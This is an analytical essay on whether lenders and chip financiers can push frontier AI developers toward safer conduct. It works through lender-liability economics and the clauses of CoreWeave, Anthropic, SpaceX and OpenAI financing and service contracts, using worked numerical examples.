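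The amount of harm that would exceed a developer's assets varies greatly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic could pay that much from the $131 billion it has on hand. A developer that rich would be unable to pay only for harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, or for smaller harms if it had already spent the money on computing.

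### Small incidents, bankruptcies and catastrophes

The same company, with assets of 100 and debts of 60, might cause harm of very different sizes. The table covers the case where victims collect before lenders do.

| Harm | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Victims' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 60 | 9,900 |

The owners pay for all of the smallest harm, so they have good reason to prevent it and the lenders have no reason to worry about it. Harms between 40 and 100 bankrupt the company, and the lenders lose more as the harm grows. In this range the lenders' interests are closest to the public's. Above 100, the lenders' loss stops growing, so they lose the same amount from a harm of 10,000 as from a harm of 100.

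The cap on lenders' losses affects which precautions they prefer. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safety projects. The first removes a 5% chance of a harm of 100, and the second removes a 1% chance of a harm of 10,000. If lenders would lose 60 in either case, the first project reduces expected losses by 3 for lenders and 5 for society, while the second reduces them by 0.6 for lenders and 100 for society. Lenders who pressed for the first project would make the developer safer in one respect, but they might draw money away from the second, which matters far more to everyone else.

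Lenders with collateral normally collect before victims do. If the collateral holds its value and covers the debt, these lenders lose nothing in any row of the table. Victims normally can't collect from chips owned by a separate financing company, because their claim is against the developer, which only rents the chips.

### Lenders who would lose in a catastrophe too

A catastrophe might also hurt lenders by destroying the value of their other assets. An insurer that lends to an AI developer may also hold mortgages, government bonds and the debts of thousands of other companies. The insurer might restrain the developer to protect those investments, even if the loan itself is safe.

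This argument is familiar from debates about shareholders and climate change. According to the theory of portfolio primacy, large index funds will press companies to reduce emissions that damage the market as a whole, because the funds own a slice of the whole market. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) was sceptical that this pressure can be relied on to slow climate change.

The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the share of the economy a lender needs to own before prevention pays for itself. Suppose a single lender provided the whole 60, and its other assets would bear 5% of the harm of 10,000, or 500. The precaution is then worth 5.6 to the lender, which is enough to justify paying 5. Few lenders hold anything like 5% of what a catastrophe would damage, and one that held 1% would save only 1.6. But if the harm were 1,000,000, a lender that bore just 0.05% of it would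 have reason to pay.

A lender's portfolio still reflects less of the harm than an index fund's. Shares lose value whenever companies' prospects worsen, while a loan loses value only if the borrower becomes less likely to repay. A disaster that took a fifth off the value of most companies would cost an index fund about a fifth of its money, but many lenders would still be repaid. Deaths and injuries affect either portfolio only through their effects on the economy.

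The people who approve a loan may also have little reason to think about the whole portfolio. A private credit fund might manage money for pension funds that invest across the economy, but its managers earn their fees from the loans they make. A bank's lending team has to explain a default on its own loan, but nobody is likely to ask it how that loan affected the bank's mortgages.

The connection weakens further over time because a lender's power over the borrower ends when the loan is repaid. The lender's other assets will still be exposed to AI catastrophes, and a model trained on the borrowed chips could remain in use long after the loan ends.

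Even a lender that takes the whole economy into account has to consider whether refusing a loan would change anything. In the example above, the precaution protects the lender's other assets from an average loss of 5. Suppose the lender insists on the precaution, the developer turns down the loan, and there is a nine in ten chance that another lender provides the money without requiring the precaution. Insisting then reduces the first lender's average loss on its other assets by only 0.5, and the lender gives up the profit on the loan. A developer with plenty of cash may not need to replace the loan at all.

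The argument is strongest when very few lenders could supply the money. Hardly any institutions could arrange a $35 billion chip purchase like the one Apollo and Blackstone organised for Anthropic's computing. If both refused to finance a developer unless it took some precaution, the developer might have to wait or pay more. But either firm could lose the business to the other, or to a supplier willing to lend its own money.

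### Making lenders pay

A law could give lenders a stake in preventing rare, extreme harm by making them pay for damage that their borrowers cannot cover. American courts have sometimes made banks pay for pollution caused by their borrowers. Shavell thought that extending liability to other parties would reduce risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the behavior of whoever causes the harm. Later economists found that when lenders lack this control, making them liable can make accidents more likely.

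Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, explain why with the example of a taxi business. The owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, the licence needed to run a New York cab, and is certain to earn $200 from it. There is a 20% chance of an accident that causes $1,000 of harm. The owner can halve that chance by taking care, which requires effort equivalent to $18. Care is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 of harm on average.

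| Lender's position | Owner must repay | Owner loses in an accident | Care is worth to the owner | Owner takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects before victims | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Collects after victims | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Collects after victims and owes them the rest | $389 | $111 | $11.10 | No |

A lender that expected the owner to take care would need these repayments to break even. A lender that could lose money in an accident requires a larger repayment when there is no accident. The owner then has less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to drive carefully. Making the lender liable for the victims' remaining losses raises the repayment further.

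Despite its apparent advantage, letting lenders collect first has a drawback, which Che and Spier identified. An owner who can promise lenders the first claim on everything will borrow $500 against the medallion and future earnings, $200 more than the business needs, and spend or hide the extra. The owner then has nothing to lose and takes no care. Real taxi owners did something similar. New York medallions were worth about $275,000 each in the 1990s, but their owners had often borrowed so much against them that injured pedestrians could collect little. Lender liability would stop this extra borrowing, so Che and Spier considered it better than no rule. They preferred a rule that lets lenders collect before victims up to the amount the business needs, here $300, and after victims on anything more. A loan that only pays for chips would mostly fall within that limit.

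The idea that higher repayments reduce care comes from *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995), which found that lender liability can increase the number of accidents. In its model, the best policy is to make lenders partly liable or to require owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money. The model assumes that the owner runs the company and has limited wealth, that the lender can't see how much care the owner takes, and that competition between lenders keeps their profits at zero.

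Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, objected that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. If only people rich enough to pay for an accident could enter the industry, the problem would disappear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such a rule might exclude some people who should be allowed in. No owner would be rich enough to pay for the largest harms that AI might cause.

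#### When the lender sets the terms

Pitchford's conclusion can reverse when the lender has a lot of bargaining power. Balkenborg (1997), in *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, found that making both lender and borrower liable is then better for society than making only the borrower liable.

A variation on the taxi example shows how this can happen. Suppose care costs the owner only $9, and a single lender, which collects after victims, sets the terms. If the lender demands $500, the owner has nothing to lose and takes no care, so the lender is paid only 80% of the time and gets $400 on average. If it demands $410, the owner has $90 at stake, just enough to make care worthwhile, and the lender gets $369 on average. A lender with no liability therefore demands $500, and the owner takes no care. If the lender must also pay victims the $500 that the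 business cannot, its average return falls to $300 with a careless owner and $319 with a careful one, so it lowers its demand to $410 and the owner takes care.

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 2001), a reply to critics, accepts that bargaining power and deep pockets both reduce the harmful effect of lender liability. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort 2005) adds that the law must put more of a lender's wealth at stake to produce proper care when the lender has more bargaining power. If the borrower has most of the bargaining power, putting more of the lender's wealth at stake may achieve nothing. Liability might therefore change how a dominant lender treats a small developer that badly needs money, but it would probably have little effect through the banks behind Anthropic's credit line.

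#### What the lender can see

Boyer and Laffont studied lenders with enough money to pay for any harm, and found that the right liability rule depends on what the lenders know about the borrower.

| What the lender can see | Effect of full liability | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Profits and precautions | The right amount of lending and care | None needed |
| Precautions but not profits | Too little lending | Partial liability |
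| Profits but not precautions | Too little care, and too little lending | Partial liability, plus a subsidy for less profitable projects |

The running example shows why it matters whether the lender can see the company's precautions. The company is worth 100 and may cause a harm of 10,000, so a fully liable lender faces a 1% chance of having to pay victims 9,900. That is an average loss of 99 on a loan of only 60. If the lender can check that the company has taken the precaution, it will require the precaution, which solves the problem and costs 5. If it can't check, it will refuse to lend, because no realistic interest rate would cover the risk.

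Lenders to AI developers are closest to the last row, since they can judge a developer's revenue far better than the safety of its models. Full liability would probably lead them to lend less, without helping them identify which developers deserved the money. Boyer and Laffont count it as a loss when lenders turn down a project worth more to society than it costs. But anyone who thinks the largest training runs are not worth their risks would see less lending as a gain.

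There is also a case for regulating precautions directly. *Extended liability for environmental accidents* (Hutchinson and van 't Veld, 2005) models companies that can take both observable and unobservable precautions. In this model, making third parties liable forces companies to bear the full cost of accidents but does not produce the best levels of care. Regulating the observable precautions without extending liability does better.

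#### Who would lend under such a rule

Lender liability might also change who lends to AI developers. Boyer and Laffont describe a model by Boyd and Ingberman in which retailers are liable for accidents caused by the products they sell. Wealthy retailers then buy from well-funded manufacturers, while retailers with few assets buy from manufacturers that also have few. Lender liability could divide the market for AI loans in a similar way, leaving the riskiest developers to borrow from lenders that could not pay for a disaster either.

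Even a large lender can lose no more than its total assets, however much it legally owes. If the lender in the running example had assets of 400, a 1% chance of losing them all would be an expected loss of 4, so it still would not pay 5 for the precaution.

Tirole (2009), in *From Pigou to Extended Liability*, studied extended liability when the parties who must pay might run out of money. Extending liability helps only if those parties know more about the risky company than the state does, and it can bankrupt healthy businesses that are made to cover someone else's losses. Tirole found that the state should extend liability among such businesses only if the survivors tend to be financially healthy when many others fail. If widespread failures tend to come with severe damage to the survivors, the state should support them instead of making them pay. An AI catastrophe that hit the whole economy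 would cause this kind of widespread damage, so lenders would be least able to pay for the harms that are too large for developers to cover.

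## What a chip-backed loan agreement requires

The theory so far suggests that lenders will guard repayment closely and leave most of a borrower's other conduct alone. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) is an actual contract to check this against. It sets the terms of a chip-backed loan of up to $3.1 billion, which Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged in May 2026.

The borrower is a separate financing company that owns the chips and holds contracts with two customers who pay to use them. CoreWeave owns the borrower and guarantees its debt. The lenders provide 71.42% of the equipment's cost, so CoreWeave has to provide the other 28.58%. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark overnight rate, and the borrower repays the loan monthly until November 2031.

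The lenders paid out in stages, mostly for equipment that was nearly ready to earn money. The chips had to be at or near the data centre, and the halls that would house them had to have electricity. The borrower also had to be free of any default each time it asked for money. The lenders could therefore easily apply pressure by refusing to pay out, but only until the drawing period ended on 30 September 2026. For the five years after that, they must rely on the borrower's promises.

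A developer that uses these chips is the borrower's customer, so it is not a party to the loan. The lenders can influence the developer only through what they require of the borrower and what the borrower can require of the developer.

### Making sure of repayment

The main financial test is the debt service coverage ratio, which divides the cash available for repayment by the debt payments due in the same period. The borrower must keep this ratio at 1.35 or higher. Each month, the borrower calculates it for the previous three months. The available cash is what customers have paid, minus the fees of the banks that administer the loan and running costs such as rent and electricity. The debt payments are the scheduled interest and principal, plus any net payments on the contracts that fix the borrower's interest rate.

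Suppose two customers each pay $200 million over three months. Running costs and fees come to $90 million, and the borrower owes its lenders $50 million in interest and $150 million in principal. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the agreement.

| Three months, in $ million | Customers pay | Costs | Cash for repayment | Due to lenders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 400 | 90 | 310 | 200 | 1.55 |
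| Customers pay a tenth less | 360 | 90 | 270 | 200 | 1.35 |
| Borrower spends 50 more on security | 400 | 140 | 260 | 200 | 1.30 |
| One customer pays nothing | 200 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 0.55 |

The borrower breaks the covenant long before it becomes unable to pay its lenders. If customers pay 10% less, the ratio reaches the covenant's limit while the borrower still has $70 million more than it owes for the period.

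The formula treats spending on security like any other cost, so if the borrower spends an extra $50 million protecting the data centre from intruders, it breaks the covenant even though it can still pay everyone. CoreWeave can repair the breach by putting its own cash into the borrower, which counts as income for the test. In this case, $10 million would be enough. The covenant still makes precautions slightly more expensive for CoreWeave, and it doesn't account for any benefit to the public.

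The borrower must also keep a cash reserve that covers the next three months' interest and the next month's principal. In the example, that would be $100 million if monthly principal payments are equal. If the reserve falls short, CoreWeave has 15 working days to top it up.

Other covenants stop the borrower from taking on new risks. It may not borrow elsewhere, apart from listed exceptions such as up to $25 million of miscellaneous debt. It may not enter a joint venture or fundamentally change its business, and it must fix the interest rate on at least 95% of the loan. It may rent out its computing only under the two customer contracts, apart from an exception whose details CoreWeave redacted.

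These restrictions largely solve the problem of asset substitution within the borrower. A company that is allowed to do almost nothing except rent particular chips to particular customers has little room to switch to a riskier plan. But the customer decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and the restrictions don't apply to the customer.

### The cash trap

Customers' payments go into an account that the lenders can take control of, and the agreement fixes the order in which the borrower spends the money. The borrower pays running costs first, then fees, interest, principal and any top-up of the reserve. CoreWeave's management fees and profits come last. In the example, $110 million would be left for these in a normal quarter.

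A cash trap is a clause that holds a project's cash for the lenders after a stated event, so that it can't reach the parent company. In CoreWeave's agreement, the event is a material breach of either customer contract that gives the customer or the borrower the right to end that contract. The trap could be triggered by a customer that stopped paying or by CoreWeave failing to provide the computing it had promised.

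While the breach continues, the $110 million that would have gone to CoreWeave each quarter goes into a separate account. The lenders still receive their interest and principal, and the balance gives them extra protection in case the customer leaves. Once the breach is over, the borrower can release the money.

The borrower must also stop paying dividends as soon as it is in default, even if it still has time to fix the problem. CoreWeave can therefore lose its income from the project well before the lenders demand early repayment or seize any chips. This gives it a strong reason to keep both customer contracts in good order, but it has a reason to care how a developer behaves only if the contracts restrict that behaviour.

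### Protecting the chips and the contracts

Lenders need to know that the chips exist and that no one else can claim them. Within 60 days of each loan disbursement, the borrower must send the lenders the serial numbers of the racks it has bought. It may sell worn-out or surplus property, but this permission excludes the chip servers. It must insure the equipment, and the lenders' representative has first claim on any insurance payout for it. The borrower's liability policies must also cover the representative, which gives the lenders some protection if they are sued.

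The customer contracts matter at least as much as the chips, because the money comes from them. The borrower needs the consent of lenders holding more than half of the loan before it cancels a contract, forgives a serious breach or changes an important term in a way that could seriously harm the borrower. It must also try to get customers to accept new equipment promptly, and it must invoice them on time.

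One clause applies when the borrower proposes to replace one of the customers. The lenders' consent is automatic if they don't object within five working days, or if the borrower judges in good faith that the new customer is at least as creditworthy as the old one. Because the clause concerns only the new customer's ability to pay, the borrower could replace a developer that tests carefully with a careless one that has more money, and the lenders would have no right to object.

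### Obeying the law

CoreWeave's agreement requires the borrower to obey the law, and the borrower makes separate promises about environmental and data protection law. But a violation breaks any of these promises only if it would reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect, meaning serious harm to the borrower's business, its ability to pay or the lenders' rights.

Suppose the borrower paid a $5 million fine for illegally exposing the personal records of a million people. The fine is just over 1% of one quarter's customer payments in the example, so the borrower would probably not have broken its promise to the lenders, however badly the leak affected those people.

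The threshold covers only events "arising in respect of the Borrower and its Subsidiaries". A disaster at a customer that trains AI models counts only if it affects the borrower, for example if the customer stops paying.

The environmental clause goes a little further than the others by requiring the borrower to make reasonable efforts to ensure that tenants and other occupants of its properties also obey environmental law. Lenders can evidently write terms that cover people who are not party to the loan, but no similar clause covers what customers do with the computing they rent. The published definitions, lending conditions and covenants do not mention AI safety, the use of AI models or cybersecurity.

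### Why the sanctions clause is stricter

The borrower must maintain and enforce policies to prevent bribery, money laundering and breaches of sanctions, which are government bans on dealing with particular countries, companies or people. This promise has no exception for violations that do the borrower little harm, but the policies need only be reasonable, so one employee's bribe would not necessarily break it. A separate covenant forbids the borrower to spend the loan in breach of anti-corruption law or on illegal business with anyone under sanctions.

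The difference probably exists because sanctions law exposes lenders to liability as well as borrowers. A bank that finances a sanctioned company may itself be breaking the law, even if the loan is small and certain to be repaid. An exception for violations that don't threaten repayment would therefore leave the bank unprotected. The agreement doesn't include reasons for its clauses, so this is an inference, but the wording supports it. The covenant forbids any use of the loan that would cause another person, expressly including lenders, underwriters and advisers, to violate sanctions.

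Environmental law complicates this explanation. Lenders have sometimes had to pay under it too, yet the borrower's environmental promise covers only violations that could seriously harm the borrower. Perhaps lenders expect a small spill at a data centre to cost them nothing, whereas even a small payment to a sanctioned company could be an offence by the lenders themselves. If so, legal exposure leads to a strict clause mainly when lending itself could break the law.

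The sanctions covenant restricts whom the borrower's computing may serve, for reasons unrelated to repayment. But governments decide who is under sanctions, and the lenders pass the restriction on without needing to investigate any customer's models or judge how dangerous its work might be.

### What the lenders can find out

The borrower must send its lenders audited accounts every year, unaudited accounts during the year, and a monthly report showing where the customers' money went. Another monthly report covers the construction and installation of equipment, and a quarterly one covers operations. The borrower must also certify that it is complying with its customer contracts and that its earlier forecasts of revenue from them were accurate.

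The borrower must give special notice of some events. It must report a default within three working days of a senior officer learning of it. It must promptly report a breach that is likely to end a customer contract, or a physical loss that costs it more than $80 million. It must report a lawsuit only if the borrower will probably lose and the result could have a material adverse effect.

The lenders' representative can inspect the borrower's records and premises, and the borrower pays for one visit a year unless there has been an event of default. Lenders can also ask for a phone call with one of the borrower's officers once a year. The earnings calls CoreWeave already holds for shareholders satisfy this requirement.

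The lenders' representative can make reasonable requests for other information about the operations and finances of the borrower, CoreWeave or the computing service they provide. This could be useful for safety, because a lender might ask what a customer was training and how it protected its models. But the borrower could answer only if it knew and its contract with the customer allowed it to tell.

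### What CoreWeave can require of OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, shows how little a cloud company may know about its customer. CoreWeave redacted the customers' names from the 2026 loan, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them, but the agreement still shows what terms a leading developer was able to get.

CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. It may collect statistics about its own service, such as uptime and error rates, but not in enough detail to reveal any of that data. CoreWeave may tell its lenders that the contract exists and who the customer is, if they need to know. It could tell them little about whether OpenAI was testing its models properly, because it has no right to find out.

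OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave requires it to obey the law and follow CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, but CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" over unlawful use or a violation of the policy. The contract lists several documents whose serious violation counts as a material breach, and the use policy is not among them.

CoreWeave's only remedy is compensation. If people harmed by OpenAI's unlawful use of the service sued CoreWeave, OpenAI would have to cover the cost, and the contract's general cap on damages would not apply. This reduces the risk to CoreWeave's lenders, since a lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct is less likely to use up the money they are counting on. Like a guarantee, it also gives them less reason to care about that conduct.

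CoreWeave may suspend the service only in a few situations:

- a court or law enforcement order expressly requires it;
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
- the two companies have agreed on a planned outage;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control prevents it from providing the service;
- OpenAI has not paid an undisputed bill after notice and a grace period.

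The security standards also allow OpenAI to request a suspension. CoreWeave has no right to cut OpenAI off over a belief that a model is dangerous. OpenAI has to warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any time in the next four months, but the published text doesn't require it to warn CoreWeave about a model's dangers.

These terms would greatly limit when a cash trap applies. In the 2026 loan, the trap applies only when a breach creates a right to terminate under section 10(b) of a customer contract. Section 10(b) of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI covers termination for a material breach. If the two customers behind the loan have the same terms as OpenAI, their failure to pay could trigger the trap, but their illegal use of the chips could not.

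CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is again firmer on sanctions. OpenAI makes a continuing promise that it is not on American sanctions lists and does not pass CoreWeave's services to others in violation of sanctions. Government sanctions rules therefore appear in both this contract and the lenders' contract with a CoreWeave subsidiary, but the published text of neither contains a rule about dangerous models.

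### What the redactions hide

CoreWeave removed details from both contracts before it published them. In the 2026 loan, it withheld the names of the customers and a technical adviser, and one of the conditions for releasing money. It also removed the heading of a covenant that requires the borrower to maintain something relating to its chip servers "in a commercially reasonable manner". American securities rules let companies withhold terms they consider immaterial and commercially sensitive. The missing passages could include a short safety condition, but most of the gaps are the length of a name, a date or a number.

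The contract with OpenAI has more important gaps. CoreWeave's filing lists the acceptable use policy and the security standards as exhibits but does not reproduce them. Even if the policy forbids dangerous uses in detail, CoreWeave could not end the contract over a violation. CoreWeave also redacted most of the time limits for fixing breaches and the caps on damages, so outsiders cannot tell how much a serious security failure would cost the company.

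An older loan suggests that the May 2026 terms are not unusual. CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) updates a chip-backed loan from May 2024 led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. Its covenants on legal compliance, environmental law, data protection and sanctions have the same headings as those in the 2026 loan, and no heading refers to AI safety, model use or cybersecurity. Unlike the newer loan, the older one has a separate covenant for calls with lenders.

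CoreWeave and its lenders changed the older loan five times in less than 17 months, once together with a limited waiver, so lenders to AI projects have regular chances to ask for new terms. The new covenants in the fifth amendment are headed "Additional Contracts" and "Fifth Amendment Financial Covenants", which suggests that the lenders were still mainly concerned with customer payments and financial ratios.

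### Four events

The cases below apply the clauses to particular events, using the 2026 loan and the invented figures from earlier. They assume that both customers have the same terms as OpenAI.

#### A customer releases a dangerous model

Suppose a customer releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospital computers. The customer keeps paying its bills, so the coverage ratio stays at 1.55. The borrower's promise to obey the law covers the borrower's own conduct, and nothing suggests that it has broken the law by renting out chips.

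If the customer used the chips illegally, it would owe CoreWeave compensation for any resulting lawsuits. CoreWeave could not end the contract, so the cash trap would not apply. CoreWeave would have to notify its lenders only if the borrower itself faced serious harm, such as from a lawsuit it was likely to lose.

The lenders would gain real power if the scandal drove away so many users that the customer could no longer pay. A missed payment would lower the coverage ratio and might trigger the cash trap. By then the model would have been in use for months, and the lenders' first concern would be finding another customer for the chips.

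#### A customer pauses training but keeps paying

Suppose instead that a customer discovers worrying behaviour in a new model and stops training it for six months. The coverage ratio depends on the cash that customers pay, so idle chips do not lower it. The ratio may even rise if the borrower pays for less electricity. A saving of $20 million would raise it from 1.55 to 1.65.

No covenant penalises such a pause. The published text of CoreWeave's contract does not excuse OpenAI from paying for reserved chips it leaves unused, although the separate order forms set the exact fees. The customer would bear the cost of the pause, and the lenders would have no financial reason to object as long as the customer could afford to keep paying.

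A pause could cause more trouble if the customer also refused to accept new equipment. For at least one customer contract, the lenders could require written proof that the customer had accepted a group of chips before lending more. A developer that paused at that stage might have delayed further lending. This can no longer happen under that loan because the drawing period has ended, but it could happen under any new loan that pays out in stages.

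#### A regulator halts a customer's training

The result depends on whom the regulator orders to stop. If it orders only the developer to stop training, CoreWeave can still supply the chips, and the developer still has to pay for them because the clause on events outside a company's control expressly does not excuse payments. The lenders would face little risk unless the order ruined the developer's business.

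If the regulator orders CoreWeave to switch off the machines, CoreWeave may suspend service, and the customer normally stops paying until it is restored. If one of the two customers paid nothing for a month, the borrower would lose about $67 million and its ratio for the quarter would fall to 1.22, breaching the covenant. CoreWeave could cure the breach by contributing about $27 million. If the halt lasted the whole quarter, the ratio would fall to 0.55 and the borrower would be $90 million short of what it owed. Covering that shortfall would use most of the $100 million reserve.

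The customer can also cancel the affected order if government action causes an outage that lasts 30 days. A different clause of the contract controls the cash trap, so the trap might not apply even while the borrower was losing a customer. The coverage ratio would be the lenders' main protection.

As an exception, a customer must keep paying for the service it cannot use if the suspension results solely from its own breach of the contract. The lenders would then be fairly safe, even though the customer was entirely at fault.

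Lenders who foresaw a shutdown might prefer customers that stay on good terms with regulators, which could somewhat reward careful developers. Once a shutdown had begun, however, lenders would benefit from ending it quickly, whether or not the model was safe, so the loan would put financial pressure on CoreWeave to get the machines running again. If the suspension followed a law enforcement or court order, CoreWeave would also have to cooperate with the customer's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order.

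#### Thieves steal a customer's model from the data centre

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model. A theft of the weights could give a dangerous model to criminals or a hostile government. The borrower would still have the undamaged chips that secure the loan, and its customers would still be paying.

The loan's specific clauses are poorly suited to a theft of model weights. The data protection promise covers personal information, not weights. The borrower must report a theft that costs it more than $80 million, but most of the loss from stolen weights would fall on the customer and the public.

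CoreWeave's contract with its customer OpenAI requires CoreWeave to protect its systems, monitor them for suspicious activity and tell OpenAI about security incidents. If thieves got in because CoreWeave had neglected these duties, OpenAI could treat the failure as a material breach and end the contract if CoreWeave did not fix the problem in time. Under the 2026 loan, that right to terminate would trigger the cash trap, and CoreWeave would lose its $110 million a quarter until the breach was over.

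This gives CoreWeave a financial reason to guard a developer's models, and of the four events, it is the one where the loan does most to encourage safer conduct. But the protection has limits. If CoreWeave repaired the weakness within the time allowed, it could argue that OpenAI had no right to terminate, even though the thieves would still have the weights. If the thieves had got in through OpenAI's own accounts, OpenAI would be mainly responsible. And when the trap did apply, it would hold back the same amount whether the stolen model wrote advertisements or could help someone build a biological weapon.

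## Developers' own borrowing and the cost of a safety pause

A bank that lends directly to a developer could use the loan contract to demand promises about how the developer tests and releases models, whereas CoreWeave's lenders have no contract with the developers that rent its chips. Developers also owe large fixed sums to the companies that supply their computing. If a developer stopped training to investigate a dangerous model, it would still have to pay its lenders and suppliers, which might discourage it from stopping.

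### What Anthropic has agreed with its financiers

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus in October 2026. They include the bank credit agreement, a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Press reports on the bank credit line give its size, term and lenders, but mention no limits on how Anthropic develops or releases models.

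The largest financing agreement is with Broadcom, which also guarantees most of the debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for equipment, and Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of these fees in notes instead of cash. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic doesn't pay it in cash at the time. A year's interest on $1 billion of notes is about $93 million at the normal rate and $136 million at the higher one.

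A developer that can pay rent in notes instead of cash can more easily afford a pause in the short run, because it doesn't have to release a model early to raise money, though it will owe more later.

Google's terms may do the opposite, because Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model for testing and missed a target, it might have to wait for Google's money. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how long it could delay a model without missing one. Amazon's money depends on how much computing Amazon delivers, which a pause by Anthropic wouldn't necessarily affect.

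According to Rijo's summary, the suppliers' terms depend on how many chips arrive and how much Anthropic earns. A supplier that can tie its money to a revenue target could also tie it to a safety target. The redacted passages might contain a safety target, but companies are allowed to redact only terms they consider immaterial, so a major safety condition is unlikely to be among them.

Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon has received Anthropic shares in return for new draws on its facility, so the facility is largely no longer debt. It expires 30 months after the listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Amazon has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's older convertible notes as already converted in practice. Amazon is therefore giving up its right to repayment without gaining voting rights.

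### What SpaceX promised its banks

SpaceX's *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026), which covers the $20 billion it borrowed in March, is a rare public example of what banks require from a frontier AI developer. The lenders include Bank of America, Citibank and JPMorgan Chase. SpaceX had to draw the money within ten days of signing, so the banks could not influence the company by withholding later payments.

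The main financial test limits SpaceX's debt to 3.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar items. After a large acquisition, SpaceX may raise the limit to 4.25 for four quarters, but only once. Suppose it owed $36 billion and earned $10 billion a year, a ratio of 3.6. If a long pause in AI development cut its earnings to $9.5 billion, the ratio would rise to about 3.8 and break the covenant. (These figures are invented and leave aside any allowance for cash.)

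The formula leaves more room for research spending than the test in CoreWeave's loan leaves for security spending. SpaceX may exclude the cost of "discretionary long-term research and development projects", up to 10% of its earnings. In the example, an extra $500 million spent on long-term safety research would leave the ratio at 3.6. But SpaceX also spends heavily on rockets and satellites, and if those projects had already used up the allowance, the cost of the safety research would count in full. Testing a finished model before its release probably wouldn't qualify as long-term research.

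The covenants have headings for sanctions, bribery, legal compliance and changes to the business, but none for AI safety, model release or cybersecurity. The agreement treats various events as follows.

| Event at SpaceX | Can the banks demand repayment? |
|---|---|
| Debt exceeds the permitted multiple of earnings | Yes, immediately |
| SpaceX uses the loan in a way that violates sanctions | Yes, immediately |
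| SpaceX breaks its general promise to obey the law | Only if it fails to fix the breach within 30 days of written notice |
| A court orders SpaceX to pay a large uninsured sum | Only if the order stands unpaid for 60 days, with no bond or stay |
| A chip-owning subsidiary defaults on debt that SpaceX does not guarantee | Only if this would seriously harm SpaceX |
| SpaceX releases a dangerous model | Not for the release itself |
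| SpaceX stops training models for 90 days | Not unless lower earnings break the debt limit |

The clause on court orders comes closest to covering harm to the public. Suppose a Grok model helped criminals attack hospitals, and the victims won $2 billion in court. SpaceX could pay them from its cash without breaching the clause. If it refused to pay, the banks could demand repayment of their loans, which gives SpaceX a further reason to compensate victims promptly. But the clause has no effect until a court issues a final judgment, probably years after the attack.

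Another clause allows the banks to act if SpaceX made a materially misleading statement in the loan documents. This could matter for safety if SpaceX had assured the banks that nothing threatened its business while it knew of a serious incident. The banks could not use this clause over the incident if the company had disclosed it or had given no such assurance.

A 90-day pause is temporary, so it doesn't violate SpaceX's promise not to "permanently suspend or cease operating a substantial portion of the business". If SpaceX gave up building frontier models for good because it concluded they were too dangerous, the banks might have a case. Their case would be weaker if SpaceX kept renting its chips to other developers, since much of its AI business would survive.

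The banks can also demand repayment if an outsider acquires at least 35% of SpaceX's votes and holds more votes than a group of approved holders. This is unlikely, because Elon Musk was expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the June listing, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*. Other shareholders can't outvote Musk, so lenders are among the few outsiders who could impose conditions on SpaceX.

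Most of these promises have probably lapsed, because SpaceX planned to repay the bridge loan from its June bond sale, according to The Desk's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance*. The loan was due regardless within six months of SpaceX receiving its listing proceeds, the Miami Herald reported. Bonds from large companies usually contain far fewer promises than bank loans. SpaceX also has a separate credit agreement with a group of banks, who amended it and granted a waiver on the day SpaceX signed the bridge loan, according to SpaceX's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026).

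SpaceX leases chips from Valor, whose chief executive is also a SpaceX director. SpaceWar, a space news site, puts total payments under the lease at about $20.2 billion. As a director, Valor's chief executive can ask about anything and raise a safety concern without relying on any clause in the lease.

### OpenAI and Oracle

Much less is known about OpenAI's bank debt. Nine banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citi and HSBC, provided its $4 billion credit line in October 2024, and OpenAI has an option to add $2 billion, according to SFNet's *Anthropic Closes $2.5 Billion Credit Facility* (2025). The line raised OpenAI's available cash and credit to more than $10 billion. OpenAI has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't check its financial tests or whether it covers safety.

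Oracle's bondholders are a step further from OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI owes them nothing directly. They need OpenAI to keep paying for its data centres. But if they worried about one of its models, they would have to persuade Oracle to act, and Oracle could do only what its contract with OpenAI allowed.

### How much a lender's threat is worth

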